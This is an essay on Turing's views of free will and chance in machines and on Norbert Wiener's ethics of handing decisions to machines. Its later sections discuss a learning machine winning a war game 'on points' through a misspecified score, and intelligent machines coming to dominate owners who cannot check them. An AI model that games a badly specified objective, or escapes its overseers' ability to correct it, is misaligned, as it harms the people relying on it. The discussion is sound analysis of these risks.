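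Suppose the atoms in a smoker's brain give him a 30 per cent chance of lighting up on any morning, so that he smokes on about 110 mornings a year. If he resolves to stop and the odds stay at 30 per cent, the laws of physics imply that he will go on smoking at about that rate. If he never smokes again, he has violated those laws. One could reply that the resolution changes his brain and so changes the odds. That is quite believable, but then his resolution works through ordinary causes, and the remaining chance only makes him less reliable.

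Eddington came to see the problem himself. The Information Philosopher quotes a 1939 passage in which he argues that behaviour within the limits of quantum uncertainty does not depend on volition if it is wholly a matter of chance. If it is not wholly chance, the limits are irrelevant, because physicists calculated them by assuming that the atoms' movements are uncorrelated.

Turing also seems to have given up his early theory. Proudfoot finds no clear reference to uncaused events and no serious use of the idea of spirit in Turing's later writings. When he discussed souls in 1950, he told theologians not to limit God's freedom to give one to an elephant.

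### The two ways out

By then other people were using free will as an argument against Turing. In his 1949 oration, Jefferson accepted that reflexes and determinism could explain much of what people do, but he thought there was "a fringe left over in which free will may act", which grew as nervous systems became more complex. Turing told the newspapers that once a computer had mastered the rules, it would think out its own moves. Illtyd Trethowan, a Catholic priest, wrote to *The Times* that people who believe that humans are free persons must ask how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions.

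Turing addressed free will directly in his 1951 broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He said that behaving like a brain "seems to involve free will", but that the behaviour of a programmed computer is completely determined. Reconciling these two facts, he said, seemed to involve us in the old controversy about free will and determinism, and there were two ways out.

Turing said that the feeling of free will which we all have might be an illusion. A computer that behaves like a brain would then lack no freedom that we have, though it might lack the feeling. Alternatively, we might really have free will, but nobody can tell this from our behaviour. In that case, he said, a machine is "a mere sham", however well it imitates a man.

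On either of these views, a person's behaviour does not reveal free will, because the person has none or because behaviour cannot show it. Turing could therefore carry on with his project while admitting that he did not know how we could ever decide between them. Whichever was correct, he said, a machine that was to imitate a brain had to appear to behave as if it had free will, and an engineer could work on that.

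Turing does not mention the answer a compatibilist would think best, which is that perhaps we have free will, it is compatible with determinism, and it shows in what we do. Suppose the shopper who got too much change would return it on an ordinary day, would return it even faster if she thought the cashier might lose his job, and would keep it if her child had nothing to eat. We can learn a good deal from her behaviour across these cases about whether she is acting on her own reasons. If freedom consists in acting on one's own reasons, as some compatibilists think, we can observe it about as well as we observe honesty. Turing's machines that learn from experience would suit this view well.

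If free will is real but invisible, so that nothing a machine does could be a sign of it, then nothing our neighbours do is a sign of it either. Turing used this kind of argument in 1950 against people who demanded to know whether a machine was conscious. He said that they would have to accept behaviour as evidence or else hold that the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. Proudfoot suggests that he could have answered doubts about a machine's free will in the same way. A critic might reply that we know about our neighbours because their brains are like ours. But he would then be relying on likeness, and would need to explain why likeness in material matters rather than likeness in behaviour.

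### A roulette wheel, radium and the digits of π

Turing suggested that a machine could appear to have free will if its behaviour depended on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Radium is radioactive, and nobody can say when a particular atom of it will decay. Turing said only that if the behaviour of such things is predictable, we do not know how to predict it. He added that a machine did not really need them, because it is easy to design one whose behaviour looks random to anybody who does not know how it works.

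Turing had described such a machine in 1948. He called a machine "partially random" if something like a die settles some of its steps, and "apparently partially random" if it looks like this but is in fact determined. He gave the example of a machine that uses the digits of π. A toy car that turned right whenever the next decimal of π was odd, and left whenever it was even, would seem to turn at random, although the digits would determine every turn.

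| Decimal of π | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | right | left | right | right | right | left | left | right | right | right |

A child watching the car will not find any pattern, and a mathematician probably won't either if the car starts at the ten-thousandth decimal. But somebody who knows the rule can work out every turn in advance. Whether the car is predictable therefore depends on what the observer knows.

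In the broadcast, Turing needed only the appearance of free will, and the digits of π provide that as well as radium does. He added that neither kind of random element solves the main problem, which is how to program a machine to imitate a brain. A car that turns at random doesn't seem to have a mind just because we can't predict where it will go.

In 1950 Turing had already considered a computer with instructions to do things such as throw a die and store the result. As Proudfoot notes, Turing wrote that people sometimes describe such a machine as having free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". He did not give his reasons, but they are not hard to infer.

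### Why chance does not make an action one's own

People usually call an action free because the agent could have done something else, or because the action began with the agent. Proudfoot argues that adding a roulette wheel to a machine provides neither of these in the sense we care about. The machine could have acted differently, but only because the wheel could have stopped at another number. The machine did not have the power to act differently if it wanted to. The action also began inside the machine, but only because the wheel is inside it.

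Suppose a tiny wheel spins in the shopper's head when she notices the extra change, and she gives the money back because the wheel stops on red. If it had stopped on black, she would have kept the money, with the same character and the same thoughts about the cashier. We could not give her much credit for returning it, because although her mother did not make her do it, she did not decide to do it herself. Lloyd makes a similar point about tossing a coin, which people usually do to settle a decision they cannot make themselves.

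To test what the wheel contributes, suppose an engineer replaces the one in a learning machine with a supply of digits of π. The machine still compares its options, tries things out and records what worked. If the wheel had made it free, it has now lost its freedom, although the only change in how it reaches decisions is the source of some digits that had no meaning for its decisions in either case.

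Someone who rejects compatibilism can accept this. He thinks a free agent needs an open future, and he can say that a machine using the digits of π doesn't have one. But he is then treating chance as only one of the things freedom requires. He still has to explain what makes one of the open possibilities the agent's own doing, and the wheel doesn't explain that.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas considered a related machine whose rules of logic allow several next steps and which picks one according to the behaviour of some radium atoms. This is in effect Turing's choice machine of 1936, with radium inside the machine replacing the outside operator. Lucas described his model as "no longer completely determinist, though still entirely mechanistic". That seems right. If so, a machine that selects among options does not originate its choices merely because their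 source is inside it.

Chance can still be useful to a machine that originates something, as it was to the homeostat and the P-type machine. These machines deserve some credit for their results, but only because they kept or rejected what chance produced, and they could have done that equally well with digits of π.

### Whether Turing rested freedom on physics

Some readers nevertheless think that physics remained important to Turing's view of the mind. They start from another sentence in the 1951 broadcast. Turing had argued that a universal machine can imitate any machine whose behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation, so a computer can imitate the brain if the brain is such a machine. He admitted that he was assuming the brain is predictable in this way, and that Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes such predictions impossible in theory.

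In *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, a 2002 lecture, Hodges says he considers this the only sentence in Turing's work that points towards something physical that a Turing machine might not reproduce. He connects it with the work on quantum mechanics that Turing did shortly before he died. Turing's friend Robin Gandy recalled him joking that quantum theorists seemed to need infinitely many dimensions, and that he was going to have about a hundred, which ought to be enough. Hodges thinks Turing was probably trying to make quantum mechanics fully predictable, which would have closed the gap in his argument about the brain.

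Proudfoot criticises Hodges for basing Turing's mature view of free will on quantum physics, and she quotes Gandy's remark that the work was almost in the "for amusement only" class. Hodges is more tentative in the lecture than this suggests. He presumes that Turing had abandoned the theory in "Nature of Spirit", because his work after the war was aimed so strongly at eliminating concepts such as will, and he only wonders what Turing might have gone on to think. If Turing really was trying to make quantum mechanics predictable, he was not looking to it for an escape from determinism.

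The gap in the argument may also matter less than it seems. Aaronson distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that could pass for a person. If quantum events in a man's brain affect what he orders for lunch, a computer may be unable to predict his order. But to pass for a human customer, the computer only has to order something that a person might want. Aaronson knows of no place where Turing drew this distinction, although it would have let Turing defend most of what he wanted to claim.

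Aaronson finds a hint of a different theory in a postcard that Turing sent to Gandy in March 1954. It reads in part: "Science is a differential equation. Religion is a boundary condition." A differential equation describes how something changes from moment to moment, and a boundary condition supplies facts that the equation leaves open, such as how things started. Two balls obey the same equation but land in different places because somebody threw them differently. Aaronson explores the idea that the universe's boundary conditions might contain a kind of freedom, even if its laws are entirely mechanical. He remains sceptical and presents the idea as an exercise in model-building.

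Aaronson uses "freedom" to mean a very strong sort of unpredictability. Physicists know the odds that a radium atom will decay within an hour, so he classes it as mechanistic even though nobody can say when it will decay. Something is free in his sense only if outside observers can't even give reliable odds. He also sees that predictability depends on who is predicting, as with the car that follows π, so he asks about the best prediction anyone could make within the laws of physics and without destroying the thing in question. He claims that free will probably requires this unpredictability, but not that it is all there is to free will.

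Aaronson's proposal is interesting, but it doesn't fit Turing's machines. Aaronson says it would be false if outsiders could predict human brains as well as they can predict ordinary computers with random-number generators. Such a computer is therefore not free in his sense. If he is right about brains, people are free in this sense and digital computers are not, whereas Turing spent his last years arguing that a digital computer could do what a brain does.

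Freedom probably doesn't require being hard to predict, either. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* gives the example of a toddler who answers "no" to every question. Her answers are completely predictable, yet she gives them to exercise her will. Aaronson could reply that nobody knows when the toddler will stop saying no. But an honest shopper's friends can be quite sure she will always return extra change, and we don't think this makes her less free.

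### Why a determined decider would feel free

Lloyd uses Turing's mathematics to explain the feeling of free will. He agrees that randomness adds no freedom, and argues that even a completely determined decider could not in general predict its own decisions. He adapts this argument from Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can tell whether any given machine will ever finish its task.

Suppose we number all the deciders that answer yes-or-no questions within some fixed number of steps, number the questions too, and put the answers in a table. Here are three deciders, with answers invented for illustration, and a fourth that gives the opposite of each answer on the diagonal.

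| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Contrary decider | no | yes | no |

The contrary decider works out what decider 1 would say to question 1 and says the opposite, then does the same with decider 2 and question 2, and so on. If a general method could predict every decider's answers within the step limit, the contrary decider could use it and also finish in time. It would then have a number in the full list, say 500. On question 500, it would have to predict its own answer and give the opposite, which is impossible. So no such method exists, and any general way of predicting decisions must sometimes take more steps than the decisions themselves.

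Lloyd concludes that a decider cannot, in general, find out what it will decide without thinking the matter through. This would explain why our decisions feel open to us while we are making them, whether or not they are determined. A machine that made decisions in a similar way might well have the same impression. If free will is an illusion, as Turing suggested, this could be where the illusion comes from. A compatibilist might add that the impression is partly true, since the decider doesn't yet know what it will decide and does have to make the decision.

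The result rules out a quick method that works for every decider, but it doesn't show that any particular person is hard to predict. It also concerns the number of steps, not the time they take, so a much faster computer could still announce a man's decision before he reached it. Lloyd imagines this case and thinks it would be demoralising, even if the man kept his sense of free will.

Being unable to predict a result also doesn't mean that one chose it. A boy partway through a long division doesn't know what the answer will be, and he may have no quicker way to find out than to finish, but he has no choice about what it is.

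### Intelligence and free will as emotional concepts

The readings that rely on unpredictability all look for freedom in the agent or in the physics. Proudfoot thinks this is the wrong place to look, because of what Turing wrote about intelligence in the last part of his 1948 report, headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". There he says that how far we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, we are hardly tempted to think it intelligent. One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not.

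Turing followed this with a small experiment. A weak chess player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room, who is either a second weak player or a man following written rules that determine each of his moves. Turing thought the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which he was playing, and said he had done something like this himself. The experiment was an early version of the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart.

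Most commentators think this game tests how the machine behaves. Proudfoot argues that it tests the interrogator, since the machine does well if the interrogator is fooled. She thinks somebody interested only in behaviour would have set the machine tasks instead of arranging a deception. On her reading, intelligence is response-dependent, like colour on some theories. On these theories, a tomato is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Similarly, a machine thinks if it seems intelligent to an average interrogator who may ask about almost anything.

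Proudfoot applies the same idea to free will. Part of Turing's reply to Lovelace was that machines surprise us, and Proudfoot thinks this is relevant to her objection. If free will is an emotional concept, whether a machine is free depends partly on how we respond to it. This would be a new kind of compatibilism, in which a machine could be completely determined and still be free.

Her 2020 formula concerns a machine that somebody is teaching to generalise from experience. The machine has free will, or is the ultimate origin of its actions, if it appears that way to average educators in the actual world. "Average" means only that the educators, like Turing's schoolmaster, don't know in detail how the machine works. The words "in the actual world" exclude imaginary machines that would need an impossibly large table of ready-made answers. The formula allows that there may be other ways to qualify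 as free. In 2017 she had sketched a stronger version for free will in general, in which something has free will *if and only if* it appears free to normal people in normal conditions.

Copeland reads the broadcast differently. In a 2013 passage that Proudfoot quotes, he says that a determined machine following something like the digits of π only imitates a partially random one. Its appearance of free will is a "mere sham", although Turing still thought it reasonable to call such a machine a brain. This reading respects Turing's insistence on appearance but omits his condition that the machine would be a sham *if* free will is real and behaviour cannot reveal it. Turing did not say that this was so. Proudfoot adds that Turing, in his reply to Lovelace, was inclined to credit a machine with originating something, which is a stronger claim than that it gave a good imitation.

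However, Proudfoot's own reading has a similar problem. Turing called intelligence an emotional concept, but he does not call free will one in any of the passages she quotes. If he had held this view in 1951, he would have had a third option, and it is hard to see why he would have told his listeners about only two and admitted that he could not decide between them. Proudfoot's theory is a natural extension of what he said about intelligence and surprise, but it is less convincing as an account of what he believed about free will.

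### The schoolmaster and the mechanic

The theory is worth testing whether or not Turing held it. Suppose a schoolmaster has been teaching a machine arithmetic for a month, and one morning it solves a problem with a shortcut he never showed it. He says the machine thought of the shortcut itself. A mechanic who knows the program had already given a copy of the machine the same lessons at higher speed, so he knew the evening before that it would use the shortcut. To him, the machine does not seem to have originated anything.

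If appearing free to somebody were enough to make the machine free, it would be free according to the schoolmaster but not according to the mechanic. Proudfoot avoids this by counting only the schoolmaster's response, which makes the machine free. The mechanic's response doesn't count because the mechanic knows too much to be a normal observer.

That is a strange reason for ignoring the mechanic. We disregard a man's opinion of a tomato's colour when he sees it under a green lamp, because the light keeps him from seeing the colour properly, but nothing is hidden from the mechanic. Apparent freedom is also more like a conjuring trick than a colour in how knowledge affects it. A physicist who knows all about light still sees a red tomato, whereas Turing thought that a machine stops seeming intelligent once we find out its rules.

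Proudfoot could answer that the mechanic is mistaken. If a brain scientist predicted from a scan that the shopper would return the money, we would not say that his prediction took the decision away from her. In the same way, the mechanic's ability to predict the short cut doesn't show that he or the programmer thought of it. The machine found it through its lessons, and the mechanic could predict it only by putting a copy through the same lessons.

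This is a good reply, but it depends on facts about the machine. If the machine originated the short cut because it found it for itself, it would have done so even if the schoolmaster had not noticed. His delight would then be evidence that the machine originated something, not part of what makes this true. A response-dependence theorist has to deny this, or at least explain why the observer's response matters when we can already point to what the observer is responding to.

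The theory works well for simpler cases. The car that follows π will always surprise people, but it does not qualify because nobody can teach it to generalise. Under the theory, observers can also be wrong, since a teacher who mistakes a machine's blown valve for initiative is not judging in normal conditions.

Proudfoot recognises that the main remaining worry is moral responsibility, which may require a more substantial kind of freedom. She replies that the worry is not new, and that philosophers with similarly modest accounts of free will maintain that people can still be fully accountable. Her reply is limited but fair, because she does not have to solve a problem that every compatibilist faces.

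But her version makes the problem harder in one way, because the normal observer is a teacher looking for things that the pupil did not learn from him. Any nursery teacher will think that the four-year-old who pockets the coins thought of it himself. Before we hold the child accountable, we want to know whether he understood that the coins belonged to someone else and could have acted on that knowledge, and we can't learn that from being surprised by him. Proudfoot's formula could at most show that a machine originates its actions, not that it can make a moral choice.

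### Wiener on stars, clouds and moral freedom

Wiener discusses chance and freedom in "Newtonian and Bergsonian Time", the first chapter of *Cybernetics*. He begins with a German children's song that asks how many stars are in the sky and how many clouds pass over the world. We can count the stars, within limits, but clouds have no lasting identity, so a meteorologist has no use for counting them and would rather know that 38 per cent of the sky over Boston is overcast.

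The planets are few and far apart, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. A film of the planets run backwards would still show a motion that Newton's laws allow, but a reversed film of a thundercloud would look absurd, because lightning would come before the changes in the cloud that normally precede it. The atmosphere also has so many particles that simultaneous readings from every weather station on earth would not give a billionth of the data needed to describe its exact state. Forecasters can therefore only give probabilities, and their forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. Wiener points out that this would be true even if the particles obeyed Newton's laws. In quantum theory, even complete data about the past and present allow only a statistical prediction.

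The French philosopher Henri Bergson had contrasted the reversible time of physics, in which nothing new happens, with the irreversible time of living things, in which something new always happens. This contrast appealed to vitalists, who believed that living things have something no mechanism could have. Wiener replied that modern automata also exist in Bergson's time. A gun-control apparatus or an automatic steering system receives messages from the world, stores some of them, and can change its rules of operation in response to past events. Its designer does not know which messages will arrive, so he has to judge it by how well it handles a range of them. Bergson's argument therefore gives no reason to think that an organism works differently from this kind of automaton.

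Wiener held that even machines had the kind of time vitalists had claimed for life, but he called this victory for the vitalists "a complete defeat". From any point of view that has to do with morality or religion, he wrote, "the new mechanics is fully as mechanistic as the old". He had given the reason earlier: "The chance of the quantum theoretician is not the ethical freedom of the Augustinian." He meant the freedom to choose between good and evil that followers of St Augustine discuss. He added that Tyche, the Greek goddess of chance, is as relentless a mistress as Ananke, the goddess of necessity.

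Wiener and the later Turing agreed that chance does not make a machine free, and that living things need no special ingredient to behave as they do. But chance had different roles in their machines. Turing could replace his roulette wheel with the digits of π because he needed only numbers that looked random. The uncertainty Wiener's machines faced came from outside, from pilots, ships and weather, so no engineer could remove it by changing a part. Even an automaton with completely fixed rules could be unpredictable, because nobody knew what outside events would affect it.

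They differed more seriously about the significance of novelty. Turing was willing to treat an interesting surprise as a sign of originality, and on Proudfoot's reading, responding to a machine in this way helps to make it free. Wiener agreed that an automaton's future, like an organism's, always contains something new. But in his account the same is true of a thundercloud, so he could not treat novelty as a sign of moral freedom. He said in this chapter that neither kind of physics supplies such freedom, but he did not say that people lack it.

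## Right, wrong and responsibility in machine decisions

Wiener thought that physics could not supply moral freedom, but he never doubted that people are responsible for what they do. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he protested against organisations in which orders only come down from above. He had also protested in a 1947 letter about missiles.

### The letter of January 1947

A research scientist working on controlled missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply. He wrote that scientists had traditionally given information to anyone who seriously wanted it, but that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was "not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain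 that somebody would use it, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. Since he did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, he had to take "a serious responsibility" in choosing whom to tell about his ideas.

Wiener's claim about missiles was too sweeping, because missiles can also shoot down bombers, which is what his wartime work on guns was meant to help do. But his argument requires only the weaker claim that somebody would probably fire these missiles at cities.

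Wiener admitted that his refusal would not stop the project. The company could apply for the paper to the government organisation that owned it, so he was protesting only "pro forma". A refusal can still be right when help is available elsewhere. If a man says he wants a knife to stab his wife, a shopkeeper should refuse to sell him one even if there is another shop across the road. Wiener also sent the letter to other scientists so that they could make up their own minds before anyone asked them for similar help.

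Some mathematicians thought that they could never bear this sort of responsibility. G. H. Hardy, Wiener's old teacher, wrote in 1940 that real mathematics has no effects on war and that a real mathematician therefore has a clear conscience (quoted in the historian Steve Heims's introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's book). Wiener called this "pure escapism".

Wiener later extended the letter's reasoning to machines that make decisions. He thought a person who hands something over remains responsible for what happens next, even if someone else does it.

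### Dubarle's governing machine

A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, only a few weeks after the book came out. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, gives the review's sensational title, which means "Towards the governing machine". Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information about things such as production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and work out what would probably happen and which decision would be best. He thought the chess-playing machines then under discussion made this believable, because government could be treated as a game with a great many players.

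Such a machine would make the State the best-informed player at every level. Dubarle thought the State could then beat everybody else without violence, by offering them a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation. If a government knew how much grain each farmer had stored and how long he could hold out, it could set a price he would hate but have to accept.

Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. A bishop in chess always moves diagonally, but people change the rules of their games as they play, partly in reaction to the results. He mentioned the Gallup Poll, which had just forecast the wrong winner of the 1948 American presidential election. He could see only two ways to make people predictable enough. Most of them would have to be either so ignorant that a skilled player could exploit them, or willing to leave their decisions to a few people with arbitrary privileges. He feared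 the result would be "worse than hell for every clear mind".

Wiener quoted the review at length in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* and thought Dubarle was right to be worried. The danger he saw was that the machine "may be used by a human being or a block of human beings" to control everyone else. He thought the machine itself was "far too crude and imperfect" to seize power. Political leaders might even gain such control without the machine, by using methods as narrow and indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. Wiener thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing something like this with game theory. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* quotes his remark that those with a power complex "find the mechanization of man a simple way to realize their ambitions".

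Wiener thought people were a nearer danger than the machines themselves, partly because the machines of the time were crude. He wrote that the machine's weakness "saves us so far". This reason gets weaker as machines improve, but better machines are also more useful to someone who wants to control other people, so the danger from people grows too.

### Handing over a decision

The 1954 edition also contains Wiener's fullest statement about responsibility for what machines decide. Wiener first distinguishes constraints, which permanently fix some of a machine's behaviour, from preferences, which only make some behaviour more likely. If the rules of chess are not built into a learning machine as constraints, it "may change without notice" into a machine that does something else entirely.

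Suppose a personnel manager lets a machine learn from thirty years of records which clerks to promote. In those records, clerks who never asked for time off were usually promoted, so the machine passes over a woman who asked for time off to look after her sick father. The manager did not want this, but he had not ruled it out.

Such a machine decides by what it has learned, and learning does not guarantee that it will share our standards. Wiener therefore warns that it will "in no way be obliged" to make the decisions that we would have made or could accept. He says that a man who throws his responsibility on a machine casts it to the winds and will find it coming back "seated on the whirlwind". When the woman complains, the manager may tell her that the machine decided. That is true, but he remains responsible, because he chose to let the machine decide and could have found out that it might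 do something like this.

He adds that this is true whether or not the machine can learn. The manager's responsibility therefore doesn't depend on the machine's ability to learn. Learning only makes the decision harder to check beforehand, so the manager has to be more careful before handing it over.

Wiener's conclusion also depends on a premise he does not state, that the machine can't take on any responsibility. If a man takes his wife to a qualified surgeon who turns out to be drunk, we blame the surgeon and not the husband. The husband handed over a decision, and most of the responsibility went with it, because the surgeon could understand what she was taking on and answer for it afterwards. If the personnel machine could do the same, the manager might be able to share the blame with it. Every machine Wiener knew was surely incapable of this, but he did not argue that all machines must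 be.

It may also seem unfair to hold someone responsible for what he could not have foreseen. Wiener, who admired the Greek tragedians, wrote that in a dangerous world punishment falls even on "him whose sole crime is ignorance". People may suffer for such mistakes without deserving blame for them. Wiener's view is more convincing when the person has been warned. The manager may not have known that the machine would penalise time off, but if he knew that it might learn a rule he would object to, we can blame him for not checking.

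Wiener extended the argument to organisations, writing that bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations are also machines when they use people as "cogs and levers and rods" instead of as responsible human beings. A clerk who sends an eviction notice because the regulations require it may be acting much as a computer would. But he can refuse, and we can ask him why he didn't, so the comparison should not excuse him.

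### The war game and the monkey's paw

In the *Science* article, Wiener said it was quite likely that the military would use learning machines to decide when to start a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there had been enough of them to teach it properly. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but destroyed the nation.

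This can easily happen. In one made-up example, each side has ten cities, and the machine gains 3 points for each enemy city it destroys and drops 2 for each city its own side loses.

| Plan | Enemy cities destroyed | Own cities lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-out attack | 10 | 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Limited attack | 2 | 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The machine selects the all-out attack, even though it would leave no survivors. A general who notices this could forbid any plan that loses more than half of the country's own cities. The machine would then select the limited attack, sacrificing one city to destroy two, because its instructions give no value to peace. The general could correct this too, but only if he thought to include peace in the instructions.

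Wiener returned to this example in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), and pointed out that nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. People could only guess at the hunger, disease and demoralisation that would follow. Those who made the lowest estimates could pass for patriots, and the generals and missile companies had their own reasons for believing that such a war made sense. So the rules of the game might be wrong because the people writing them did not want to look closely at what they were leaving out.

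Wiener's favourite illustration was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A soldier back from India shows a family a dried paw that grants wishes, and warns them about it. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where the son works tells the parents that their son has been killed in the machinery and that the company is offering them £200. They wish their son back and hear his ghost knocking at the door, and the father uses the last wish to send it away. The father got exactly the £200 he had wished for, but he had not made his son's survival a condition of the wish.

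Wiener also liked the story of a fisherman who opens a jar and frees a genie who has sworn to kill him. In 1954 he compared a machine that can't learn to the paw, because it is "completely literal-minded", and a learning machine to the genie, because it may make decisions we don't accept. By 1964, however, he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too.

The later view is better. A learning machine can pursue its score in ways that surprise its owner and still follow the score literally, as Samuel's checkers program would have done with a misplaced minus sign. Its owner therefore can't check all its decisions in advance, and he may also have asked for the wrong thing.

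### The bottle factory and the purpose we really desire

People often ask for the wrong thing and correct themselves later, as a cook tastes the soup and adds more salt. In 1964 Wiener explained that we usually get what we want through this kind of feedback, comparing each stage with what we expected and turning back before it is too late. We lose this protection if the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in an automatic car on its first trial unless it had a handle he could use to take control when it headed for a tree.

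The handle only helps if he can reach it in time. Wiener had made this point in 1960 with the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. If the factory makes 50,000 bottles a day and can sell only 30,000, the owner has 3.6 million unsold bottles after 180 days. If he doubles the machine's speed and sales stay the same, the surplus grows by 70,000 bottles a day instead of 20,000 and reaches 12.6 million in the same period. To keep it down to 3.6 million, he would have to notice the problem in about 51 days, which is three and a half times as fast as before, even though the machine is only twice as fast.

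Wiener's other example was "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and can't stop it. Even if the right spell was somewhere in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Safety depends on how quickly someone can discover that something is wrong, work out what to do and do it.

After these examples comes the article's best-known sentence. Wiener says that if we use a machine that acts too quickly and irrevocably for us to get the information we need to interfere effectively once we have started it, we had better be sure that we have put into it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

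The condition that the owner can't interfere with the machine is as important as the warning. The owner of a slow bottle machine can start with a rough idea of what he wants and improve it every Friday when he counts the stock. He has to get the purpose right the first time only if he can't interfere. So an owner can make a machine safer by specifying its purpose better, or by slowing it down and watching it more closely.

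Wiener doubted that people could rely on foresight alone. In 1964 he discussed "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. He thought they were useful against dangers already recognised but of very little value against others.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues opened their 2016 paper on artificial intelligence, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by quoting Wiener's passage from 1960. To meet his demand, they proposed that designers build a robot to satisfy a person's preferences rather than give it a fixed purpose. The robot would not know these preferences at first but would learn about them from what the person did. Russell quoted Wiener again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where he argued that machines should remain uncertain about what people want.

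This proposal restores some of the feedback, since the person keeps providing evidence about what he wants while the robot is working. But the difficulty in the words "really desire" remains. A robot that watched a smoker all day might conclude that he wanted cigarettes, when he really wanted to stop.

### Whether an intelligent machine can be a slave

In the same 1960 article, Wiener compared the machine with a slave. He accepted that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but he thought it was also self-contradictory, since the owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help him but still does as he is told. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", Wiener wrote, and he imagined how often a clever Greek slave must have dominated the actions of a duller Roman master. He thought the rule of machines that Samuel Butler had predicted would come nearer as machines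 became more intelligent.

A real Greek slave had wishes of his own. He might have given his master bad advice about a marriage because he hoped to inherit the house, and could have been blamed for it. If an intelligent machine is like him in this respect, it makes choices in the full sense. That would be hard to reconcile with Wiener's 1954 view that people are responsible for what machines decide.

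A slave does not need wishes of his own to dominate his master. Suppose a loyal Greek slave understands the grain trade and his Roman master does not. The Roman asks what to buy, can't judge the answer, and buys whatever the Greek suggests. After ten years the Greek is running the business, though he has never disobeyed an order. A machine without a will could dominate its owner in the same way if the owner depends on it and can't check its output.

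The paradox also makes better sense on the second reading, as a claim about methods, because then it is true and almost obvious. If the Roman tells the Greek exactly what to do at every step, he gets no benefit from the Greek's intelligence. He has to let the Greek do things that he would not have thought of himself. As a claim about aims, the paradox is probably false, because intelligent people sometimes devote themselves entirely to someone else's aims, and Samuel's program learned to beat him at checkers although its only goal was to win.

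Wiener does not seem to have thought of the machine as a moral agent. In the article he calls the problems of a person working with a faster machine "quasi-moral". He reserves "directly moral" for the position of a scientist whose work may have effects long after his death. In *God and Golem*, Wiener says a game-playing machine's next move may not be the best choice, "but it is a choice". He means only that the machine selects the legal move with the highest score.

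Even if the machine were a chooser like the Greek, its owner would still be responsible. If a Roman knew that his slave hated the neighbours but sent him to their house with a burning torch, both men would be responsible for the fire. In 1954 Wiener said that people keep "a full responsibility", which is compatible with others being responsible too. If two men push a car off a cliff together, each is fully responsible. So the slave paradox is consistent with Wiener's ethics on either reading, though if machines became choosers he would have needed to say what they were responsible for.

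### The gadget worshipper

In 1964 Wiener described the "gadget worshipper", an engineer or organiser who prefers a mechanical slave. He loves power and is impatient with human beings because they are unpredictable. His staff are meek and hard-working and show little initiative. He is delighted to learn that a machine can do some of their work, because it is quick, no one answers him back, and he doesn't have to show it any consideration. He can also use it for something shady without getting a questioning look.

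Wiener suspected that gadget worshippers also want to avoid responsibility for dangerous decisions, though he admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any particular case. They may place the responsibility on chance, on superiors whose policies they can't question, or on a machine that they don't fully understand but that has "a presumed objectivity".

Wiener found the same wish to avoid responsibility in older cases. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, said in his defence that he was following orders. Some of the men in a firing squad get blank cartridges, so each man can tell himself that he may not have fired a bullet, even though the prisoner is still shot. Wiener was sure that the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war would ease his conscience in a similar way.

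He was a little unfair to the sailors. Drawing lots gives everybody the same chance of surviving, which is better than letting the strongest decide, so they may have wanted to be fair as well as to avoid blame. But the lot only settles who will die, and the sailors remain responsible for having decided to kill somebody.

People can use a machine to make a decision without evading responsibility. A football referee may rely on a camera to check whether the ball crossed the line, and we would think less of him if he ignored it. He can say what the camera measures and why it is more reliable than his eyes, and he takes responsibility for using it. The gadget worshipper's machine, by contrast, protects him only as long as nobody, including himself, looks too closely at how it reached its decisions. A bank manager who dislikes refusing loans might be glad that he can't explain why the computer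 rejected an application, because then the customer can't argue with him.

### What to leave to people

Wiener wanted people to keep using machines. In 1964 he recommended that we "render unto man the things which are man's" and leave to the computer what belongs to it. A computer is faster and more consistent, and can do in a day what would take a team a year. The brain is better with vague ideas, including those in poems and paintings, which a computer would have to reject as formless.

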